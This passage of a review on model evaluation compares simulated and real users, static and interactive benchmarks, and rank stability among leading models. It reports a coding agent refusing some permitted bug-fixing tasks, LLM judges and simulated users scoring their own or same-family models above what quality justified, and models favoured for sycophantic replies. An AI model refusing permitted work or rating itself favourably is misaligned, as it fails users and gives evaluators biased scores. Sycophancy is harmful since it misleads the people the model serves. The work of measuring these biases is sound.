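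### Training on real conversations

Chang and colleagues could test a simulated user more directly, because they had real conversations about the same questions. Their simulated user was GPT-4o, which was given the quiz question. At each turn, it either wrote the next message to the chatbot or, if the conversation had already answered the question, chose an option. The researchers then trained it on the ChatBench conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. They ran ten conversations per question and compared the share of correct answers with that of real users.

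The table shows the correlation between each prediction and real users' accuracy, question by question:

| Prediction based on | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| IQA-EVAL's simulated user | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o as user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o as user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

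Before training, the simulated user was right too often because it didn't make the mistakes that people make, and its accuracy on many questions was 100%. Neither this untrained version nor IQA-EVAL's simulated user predicted real users clearly better than the free-text test, which involves no user. For Llama-3.1-8B, both predicted them much worse than that test did.

Training helped considerably, though for Llama-3.1-8B the gain over the free-text test was only 0.04. The typical error per question was still 15 to 17 percentage points. The simulator was also trained on conversations with the same two chatbots, so it is unclear how well it would predict people's results with a third. Because the experiment included only two models, it can't show whether a trained simulator ranks models correctly.

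The simulated patients in the Oxford trial predicted people's results poorly, and they also did better than the real participants. A language model playing a patient may recognise the right condition in a list of suggestions, which many people in the trial failed to do. If so, a test with simulated patients would not show the accuracy lost when real users draw conclusions from the model's replies.

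### Politer, wordier and better informed

Several studies have since compared people and simulated users on the same tasks. In one of the largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users took 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or returning a purchase, to the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

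The conversations help explain the gap. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a user. Only 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users tended to give all the details at once, whereas a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. Simulated users also complained less when things went wrong. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports similar differences in ordinary chats, where simulated users were wordier, disclosed more and were more easily satisfied.

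However, simulated users don't always make a model look better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted shopping tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent completed them with a simulated user. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States, while those that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39% of the time with people. The sorting partly explains the first result, because a task may fail five times in a row by chance and will then tend to do better on any retest. It doesn't explain the second, though each level had only three tasks.

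Changing the simulated user can affect the success rate as much as changing the model. The same agent's success rate on the same 115 tasks was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two models could easily swap ranks just because they were tested with different simulated users.

The simulated user's errors also depend on whom it replaces. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 51% of the time and the simulated user's predictions were off by 12 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39% of the time and the predictions were off by 20 points. If one model handled dialect better than another, a test with this simulated user would probably not show it.

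Knowing too much can also change how a simulated user argues. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares simulated replies with what real users wrote next in the same conversations. Real users object more when the assistant challenges a view they have stated as their own, but the study's main GPT simulator hardly showed this pattern. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. In tests where a user insists on a wrong answer, a simulated user that gives up its mistake too readily can hide the fact that a model would have given in to a real person. Two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, as did the GPT simulator when its prompt limited what it knew.

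More realistic prompts don't reliably solve these problems. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their own findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. Models trained on real users' messages have had mixed results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduces one, UserLM-8b, whose requests are less direct and less orderly than those of a prompted assistant. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found it closer to real behaviour in general chat. In the customer service tasks, it scored only 62 for similarity and sometimes introduced itself as the service agent.

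### Whether the order survives

Simulated users can be unrealistic in all these ways and still produce the correct ranking of models. Testing whether they do requires evaluating several models, each with both real and simulated users, and few studies have done this. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison used only one agent, so it can't answer the question.

Dou and colleagues compared nine models in conversations with real and simulated users. People rated the real conversations from 1 to 10, and GPT-4o rated the corresponding simulated ones. The study tried eleven versions of the simulated user, some with a detailed profile of how a particular person writes and behaves. The rank correlation between the human and GPT-4o ratings of the nine models was between 0.85 and 0.97 for maths tutoring, but only 0.17 to 0.47 for writing documents.

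The difference probably comes more from the models than from the simulated users. In tutoring, the models' average ratings from people ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, so there was a clear order to recover. In writing, seven of the nine models had averages between 8.45 and 8.82, and another group of people might have ordered them differently. The simulated ratings did identify the two weakest models, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. An ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps, is therefore around 0.9 for most versions, even though the rank correlation is low.

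The study's main figures, 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, measure agreement across 27 groups of conversations rather than the ranking of models. Each group covers one model and one level of difficulty or type of document. Profiles raised this agreement from 0.61 and 0.55, but they did not improve the ranking of the tutors. The version without profiles that reasoned before each message had a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the version that did best on the 27-group measure. With nine models, that difference amounts to a few places, but it suggests that a more lifelike user does not automatically give a better ranking.

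The order of models by correct final answers looks much less stable than their order by ratings. In tutoring, both people and simulated users submitted a solution at the end. Seven models were in both the original study and a later one with only simulated users, and the rank correlation between their order with people and their order with simulated users is about zero. Phi-3 Medium came first with people, at 79%, and sixth with simulated users, at 51%. This comparison is rough because the problems differed, each human score comes from 50 conversations or fewer, and Dou and colleagues had removed the conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away immediately. But correct final answers are the measure closest to question answering, and on that measure the results with people don't support the simulated ranking.

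*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched real and simulated users more closely. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a Llama model and ranked them by preference. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using what that person had written about themselves two years earlier. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their combined rankings put the four versions in the same order as people's. When they only read the real transcripts, the top two versions swapped places, but people had ranked those two almost equally.

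The same simulated users were poor at predicting individuals' preferences. They picked a person's favourite version 32% of the time after holding their own conversations and 40% of the time after reading the real conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The overall order can still be right because errors about individuals largely cancel out over more than 1,800 rankings.

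A simulated ranking may also match the human one because simulated users share people's biases. People and simulated users had a similar preference for longer and more sycophantic replies, and the two versions that both groups preferred gave more of these. Simulation would then be fine for predicting votes, but it wouldn't help decide whether people vote for the better answers.

Results on other tasks are similar. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle a user's emotions, and the rankings from two simulated users had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking from human comparisons. *AutoSim* (2026) compared its ranking of conversational search systems with one by NIST, which relies on trained assessors rather than real users. Kendall's τ was 0.66, so the two rankings put about 17% of the pairs in opposite orders. One strong system came 10th instead of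 3rd.

Simulated users usually detect large differences between models, even when they get the scores badly wrong. They are much less reliable for models that people rate about equally, and those models are the most likely to change order.

### Models from the same family

A test may also be unfair if the simulated user, the judge and one of the tested models come from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) tests LLM judges for this kind of bias, controlling for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour other models from their families, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality justified.

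Dou and colleagues found no self-bias in the five judges they compared. GPT-4o rated its own tutoring highest, but three of the other judges and people also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest. A judge may rate a related model highly because that model is good, so a high rating alone doesn't prove bias.

Simulated users are harder to check because they affect the conversation as well as its score. In *EIBench*, each of the two simulated users scored the model it was built on higher than the other simulated user did. Without those two models, the simulated users' rankings had a correlation of 0.93, so the disagreement was mostly about those two.

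*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a test that replaced the simulated user and the judge together. Claude models originally filled both roles, and the researchers reran the conversations with GPT-5.4 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro in both. Every tested model scored lower than it had with Claude in those roles. When GPT-5.4 was the simulated user and judge, its own score fell 13 points and the other two models' scores fell 25 on average, which gave GPT-5.4 a relative advantage of about 12 points. When Gemini filled both roles, its own score fell 8 points and the others' fell 5, which left it at a slight relative disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in all three setups.

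An advantage of 12 points is larger than most gaps between leading models and could easily reverse their ranking. Since the effect can also go the other way, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of related models. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) sets the sensible rule that the simulated user, the judge and the tested model must come from three different families. This is hard to do when most strong models come from a few developers. The paper's own main experiment doesn't follow the rule, because a Gemini model is both user and judge, and two of the 17 tested models are also Gemini. A repeat with a DeepSeek judge fixes only part of the problem, because the user is still Gemini.

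In *IQA-EVAL*, GPT-3.5 served as the simulated user, the judge and one of the five tested models. Li and colleagues added an instruction to be impartial and concluded that the bias was small because GPT-3.5's scores barely changed. This is weak evidence, since a biased judge may well stay biased despite the instruction. They also averaged the ratings of several judges, which is a better check and slightly raised the agreement with people. When GPT-3.5 was both the user and the tested model, it had no obvious advantage in accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

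### The case for an artificial user

Some researchers would object that realism is the wrong standard. When people test two models, the difference in results also depends on who used each model, how tired they were and how much they already knew. A simulated user can hold these factors constant. In their later test of 18 models, Dou and colleagues used the same profiles and tasks for every model. Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations work similarly. They are artificial, but a trial with people could hardly have isolated the effect of splitting up the facts.

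The argument is sound for questions about cause. If two models face the same simulated user and only one fails to ask for a missing fact, the difference comes from the models. But how much that failure should count depends on how often real users leave facts out. In the example with models A and B, a simulation could measure the four accuracies well and still rank the wrong model first, because it can't measure x. Running more simulated conversations makes the result more precise but doesn't make x more accurate.

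Evaluators can combine real people and simulated users. They could estimate from a modest number of real conversations how often people omit facts, challenge answers or give up, and then have the simulated user do these things at the same rates. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. If evaluators care only about the top three of twenty models, people need to test only those three and perhaps the next two. At Dou and colleagues' prices, 1,250 human conversations with each of five models would cost about $33,000, compared with $133,000 for all twenty.

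## How often the order of models changes

When models differ widely in ability, benchmark scores and human preference usually rise together. A much stronger model tends to know more, reason better and write more clearly, so it will score higher on almost any test. The order changes mostly among models of similar ability, where it is also hardest to tell a real change from noise.

### Agreement across a wide range of ability

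In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmarks with human evaluations of four Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. At least three annotators rated each pair on a seven-point preference scale. Most benchmarks, including MMLU's nutrition questions and Natural Questions, correlated highly with the human evaluations.

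There were exceptions. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse evaluations on prompts that were about safety or were designed to provoke dishonest or harmful replies. Human evaluations of open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks, which surprised Schaeffer and colleagues because some of the benchmarks test this skill.

Each of these correlations is based on only four models. If two rankings of four models are unrelated, their rank correlation will be 0.8 or higher one time in six. The models were also four sizes of the same design, and most abilities improve with size, so two measures could agree closely here and still disagree about models of similar size from different companies. The annotators read other people's conversations, so the study doesn't measure users' own ratings.

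Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They recruited people to talk to one of seven voice models for ten minutes and collected 776 ratings. The models' average scores on 40 audio tasks correlated at 0.85 with user satisfaction, but with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. This is good evidence that benchmarks and satisfaction agree to some extent, but it can't show how closely. Users also complained about long-winded replies and robotic speech, which the benchmarks did not emphasise.

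Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) made a much larger comparison in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, though it measures something slightly different. They analysed about 128,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Across 106 models, a model's average score on up to seven benchmarks had a correlation of 0.66 with the accuracy of its answers to Arena users' prompts, as scored by an LLM judge. Models that do better on benchmarks therefore tend to answer real users' questions more accurately, but this doesn't show that people prefer those models. Differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model, so someone who tries two models on a few questions will learn little about which is more accurate.

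Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much users' tastes differ. For 53% of users, the best of ten models differed from the best one for the average user. But each user's own best model would win only 55% of votes against the average user's best model, where 50% would mean no improvement. By this estimate, the order of models often differs between users, but using a model other than their best usually makes little difference to them. The figures come from a statistical model of past votes, so a live experiment could give different results.

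Agreement with human ratings also depends on the benchmark. In *RSI Arena*, the overall benchmark results of ten models had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, and about 0.65 is enough to rule out chance with that many models. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, which has an LLM judge rate chat answers, and 0.77 for the science questions in GPQA, but only 0.10 and -0.30 for two mathematics competitions. A model can do better at competition mathematics by reasoning at length before giving a short final answer, whereas voters tended to prefer longer answers.

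The language of a benchmark also affects how closely its ranking of models matches people's votes. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found a rank correlation above 0.80 between models' average scores on Basque benchmarks and people's votes on the models' Basque. The average score on English benchmarks had a positive but non-significant correlation with the votes, and the average on Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with them.

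IQA-EVAL reports similarly high rank correlations for accuracy with simulated users. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between automatic ratings of assistants' individual replies and the share of simulated conversations that resolved the user's problem.

### Why agreement fades among the leaders

A high correlation over all models can coexist with an almost random order among the best few. Take ten invented models:

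| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (%) | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 80 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 48 | 40 |
| With users (%) | 73 | 71 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 60 | 54 | 48 | 42 | 36 |

Models E to J have the same rank in both rows. The top four rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the benchmark and 2, 4, 1, 3 with users, so their squared rank differences add up to 10. The rank correlation over all ten models is 1 - (6 × 10)/(10 × 99) = 0.94, but among the top four it is 1 - (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0. The benchmark is therefore very good for ruling out model J, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and D.

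Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose that each model's interactive score equals its benchmark score plus a deviation that has nothing to do with the benchmark. If s is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores and e that of the deviations, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 15 and e = 5, r is 0.95. Among leading models whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of only 2, r falls to 0.37 because the gaps between the models are much smaller while the deviations are as large as before.

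Similar effects appear in comparisons that involve no users. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares language models as starting points for reward models, which score answers during training. Some benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the results but were much worse at identifying the top few models. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models are included. Two reasoning benchmarks had a rank correlation of -0.64 in one set of 188 models, but about 0.5 across a wide range of model sizes.

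Buyers mostly choose among strong models, so the correlation within that group matters more to them. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, by how well they played dialogue games. Kendall's τ between this ranking and the one from Arena votes was 0.60, so 8 of the 10 pairs of models were in the same order in both. The game ranking's τ was 0.40 with GPQA and 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Five models are too few for any of these figures to be significant, and much of the disagreement came from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third in the games and 91st on Arena.

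### How many answers it takes

If two models are equally good, an experiment will rank each one first about half the time. A small real difference changes this only a little. Suppose users of model A are right 51% of the time and users of model B 49%. With 100 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and B will come out ahead in 39% of experiments. Anyone who compared those results with a benchmark that correctly ranked A first would see a rank reversal caused only by sampling error.

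The number of answers needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true accuracies with users. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Near 50% accuracy, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 answers per model, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,360.

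The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but several answers from one person are not. Someone who is good at mathematics, or at using chatbots, will tend to do well on all of their questions. If each person gives m answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of c, the evaluator has to multiply n by

1 + (m - 1)c

Participants in ChatBench each answered nine questions with a chatbot. If the correlation c between one person's answers were 0.1, the multiplier would be 1.8, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 2,830 answers from 314 people per model. With no correlation, 175 people per model would be enough. If c were 1, each person's other eight answers would add no information, and the evaluator would need 1,570 people per model. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking each person more questions.

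The choice of questions also adds noise. The reversals by subject in Lee and colleagues' 2022 quiz were based on only six questions per subject. Hundreds more participants would not have shown whether the reversals also occur with other questions. Using the same questions for every model reduces this noise, because a hard question then lowers all the scores.

To establish a reversal, an evaluator has to show that model A is ahead on one measure and that model B is ahead on the other. Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would seem to differ at the 5% level. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables of data, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between the rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same size shrinks exponentially as both grow. The rate depends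 only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart, so if two models are nearly equal, even two versions of the same test may disagree until both are very large. A rank correlation of 0.8 between a benchmark and an interactive test might therefore be as high as the interactive test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

### Coding agents over eight turns

Three comparisons from 2026 include both fixed and interactive tests, though none is a plain question-answering test with human users. The largest changes in order come from Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, who tested eleven coding agents on 72 software bugs. A simulated user opens with a request that may be vague or blame the wrong cause, and gives more information in later turns. The software's own tests run after every turn. The table gives the percentage of bugs that the four leading agents had fixed within a given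 number of turns. The first column of figures comes from 42 other bugs, for which the agents worked in a single turn:

| Agent | Single-turn tasks | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9 | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
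| Grok-4.6 | 59.5 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

These four agents ranked in six different orders across the eight possible turn limits. Fable 5.1 was first after one turn and last after eight, while GPT-6 Astra went from last to first.

Some of the six orders depend on ties, and the final gaps are tiny. After eight turns, GPT-6 Astra had fixed 59 bugs, Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 58 each, and Fable 5.1 55. Fable refused some tasks, which counted as failures. Among the eleven agents, only 5 of the 55 pairs differed significantly after the first turn, and only 5 differed significantly in whether they fixed the bug at all. These results are stronger evidence that Fable's large lead on the single-turn tasks disappeared than that GPT-6 Astra is the better agent in conversation.

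The order changed even more across the wider group of models. Between the first turn and the eighth, 21 of the 55 pairs reversed, and the rank correlation was only about 0.15. But the first turn differs from a usual single-turn test because the opening request often leaves out useful information, so the first-turn score partly measures how well an agent guesses.

Wu and colleagues also used a score that gives full marks for a fix in the first turn and less for each extra turn. Opus 5 came first on this score and GPT-6 Astra fourth. The score separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents, so counting turns made the differences between agents clearer. A developer who doesn't mind a long conversation could still reasonably prefer GPT-6 Astra.

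In a further experiment, four agents worked on 50 of the bugs with an ideal user, who always described the problem clearly and had the right idea about its cause. Three agents did better with this user than with the more realistic one, and Kimi K3 did worse. The order of the four was the same with both users, although GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3 was twice as large with the ideal user.

### Guiding a person through a task

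*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants in smart glasses. The model sees what the wearer sees and gives spoken-style instructions, for example to help a blind person clean up broken glass. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the wearer in a virtual house or workplace. A task succeeds only if every required object ends up in the right state.

For eight of the models, the researchers also made static versions of the 120 tasks. They stopped the recording just before the assistant had to respond and asked one question, such as where an object was or what the person should do next. The table gives the percentage of successes over all tasks:

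| Model | Static | Rank | Interactive | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7 | 1 | 41.7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 | 2= | 30.8 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3 | 2= | 31.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5 | 4 | 30.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2 | 5 | 33.3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 6 | 20.8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | 7 | 20.0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 8 | 28.3 | 6 |

Every model scored 11 to 31 points lower on the interactive tasks than on the static ones, but the order of the models changed much less. Only 5 of the 28 pairs of models reversed, the rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.78, and Fable 5.1 came first in both. Opus 4.8 trailed Luna by 12 points on the static tasks and led it by 8 on the interactive ones. With 120 tasks, each of those gaps is less than two standard errors, so even this reversal is uncertain.

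The static questions don't cover everything the interactive tasks require. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best static score for guiding someone step by step, 60%, but succeeded on only 10% of the interactive guidance tasks. Naming the right next step is easier than noticing, several steps later, that the person has put something in the wrong place. Each category has only 20 tasks, so Gemini's exact rank in the guidance category means little.

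To check the simulated person, the researchers had three people take over its role on 36 of the tasks. Fable 5.1 was the best of four assistants with all three people, but whether Muse Spark 1.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher depended on who was following the instructions. This supports Fable's first place, but all three people were acting in the simulator and carrying out the assistant's guidance, which someone at home might ignore.

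### A reversal too large for chance

The clearest reversal among the three comparisons comes from QH-Bench, a safety test introduced in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tests how models respond to risky situations that Chinese teenagers might describe, using 715 single messages and 100 conversations with four prewritten user messages each. An LLM judge scores each single reply or whole conversation from -2 (clearly helping with something dangerous) to 2 (a safe and useful response).

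Across 13 open models, the rank correlation between the single-message and conversation parts was 0.73, and 16 of the 78 pairs of models changed order. InternLM2.5-20B led on single messages with 1.14, while GLM-4-32B was sixth with 0.46. In the conversations, GLM-4-32B was first with 1.31 and InternLM2.5-20B was joint third with 0.65. The 95% intervals for these two models don't overlap in either part, so their reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

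However, the conversations and single messages describe different situations, so the extra turns may not explain the change in order. GLM-4-32B could simply be better at the situations in the conversations. The judge also agreed exactly with a human annotator in only 73% of checked cases, and it gave the lower score in 38 of the 40 disagreements. This strictness wouldn't change the ranking if it applied equally to every model, but the check didn't include any GLM models.

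QH-Bench is also a real example of range restriction. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between single-message and conversation results is 0.73. Among the six models that did best on single messages, it is about -0.6, and among the other seven, it is about 0.86. With only six models, a value of -0.6 could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the best models on single messages tend to be worse in conversation. But the overall correlation would not have helped someone choosing among those six.

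### The cost of choosing by benchmark

A buyer who picks the top model on a benchmark needs to know how much better another choice would have been. This difference is the best interactive score among all the models minus the interactive score of the benchmark's top model. In Laban and Hayashi's mathematics tasks, Llama 4 Scout had the highest score on the complete questions and scored 67.0% when the facts arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 had the best score in that condition, 70.7%, so the difference was 3.7 points. In ChatBench, GPT-4o was the better model both alone and with users, so the overall difference was zero.

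The table adds the three tests from 2026. For QH-Bench, it uses the percentage of conversations in which the model avoided a negative score, meaning the model did not help with the risky behaviour.

| Test | Top model on the fixed test | Its interactive score | Best interactive score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBench | GPT-4o | 75 | 75 (GPT-4o) | 0 |
| InteractiveWorld | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0 |
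| Sharded mathematics | Llama 4 Scout | 67.0 | 70.7 (GPT-4.1) | 3.7 |
| UserSWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.4 | 81.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | 5.5 |
| QH-Bench | InternLM2.5-20B | 70 | 87 (GLM-4-32B) | 17 |

The rank correlation is a poor guide to how much performance is lost by choosing the model with the top single-turn score. That loss is the gap between two models, while the correlation reflects changes in order anywhere in the ranking. The correlation was about the same in InteractiveWorld and QH-Bench, but the loss was zero in one and 17 points in the other. In UserSWE, the correlation between the first and last turns was close to zero, yet the top single-turn agent finished only four bugs behind the agent that did best interactively.

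Noise exaggerates the interactive performance lost by choosing the model with the best single-turn accuracy, because the model with the highest interactive score was probably a little lucky. If seven equally good models each had an independent standard error of 3 points, the best of them would on average appear about 4 points ahead of a model picked in advance. The 3.7-point gap in the mathematics tasks, where the top seven models were within 5 points of each other, could therefore be entirely noise. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to find the best interactive model and the other half to measure its lead.

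A buyer who tests a few of the benchmark's leaders in interaction before choosing can also end up closer to the best model. In UserSWE, the top two agents on the single-turn tasks were Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. A buyer who tried both over eight turns would have picked Opus 5 and ended 1.3 points behind the best agent instead of 5.5. In QH-Bench, testing the top two would not have helped, because the runner-up on single messages did worse in conversation than the leader. The buyer would have had to test six models to find GLM-4-32B.
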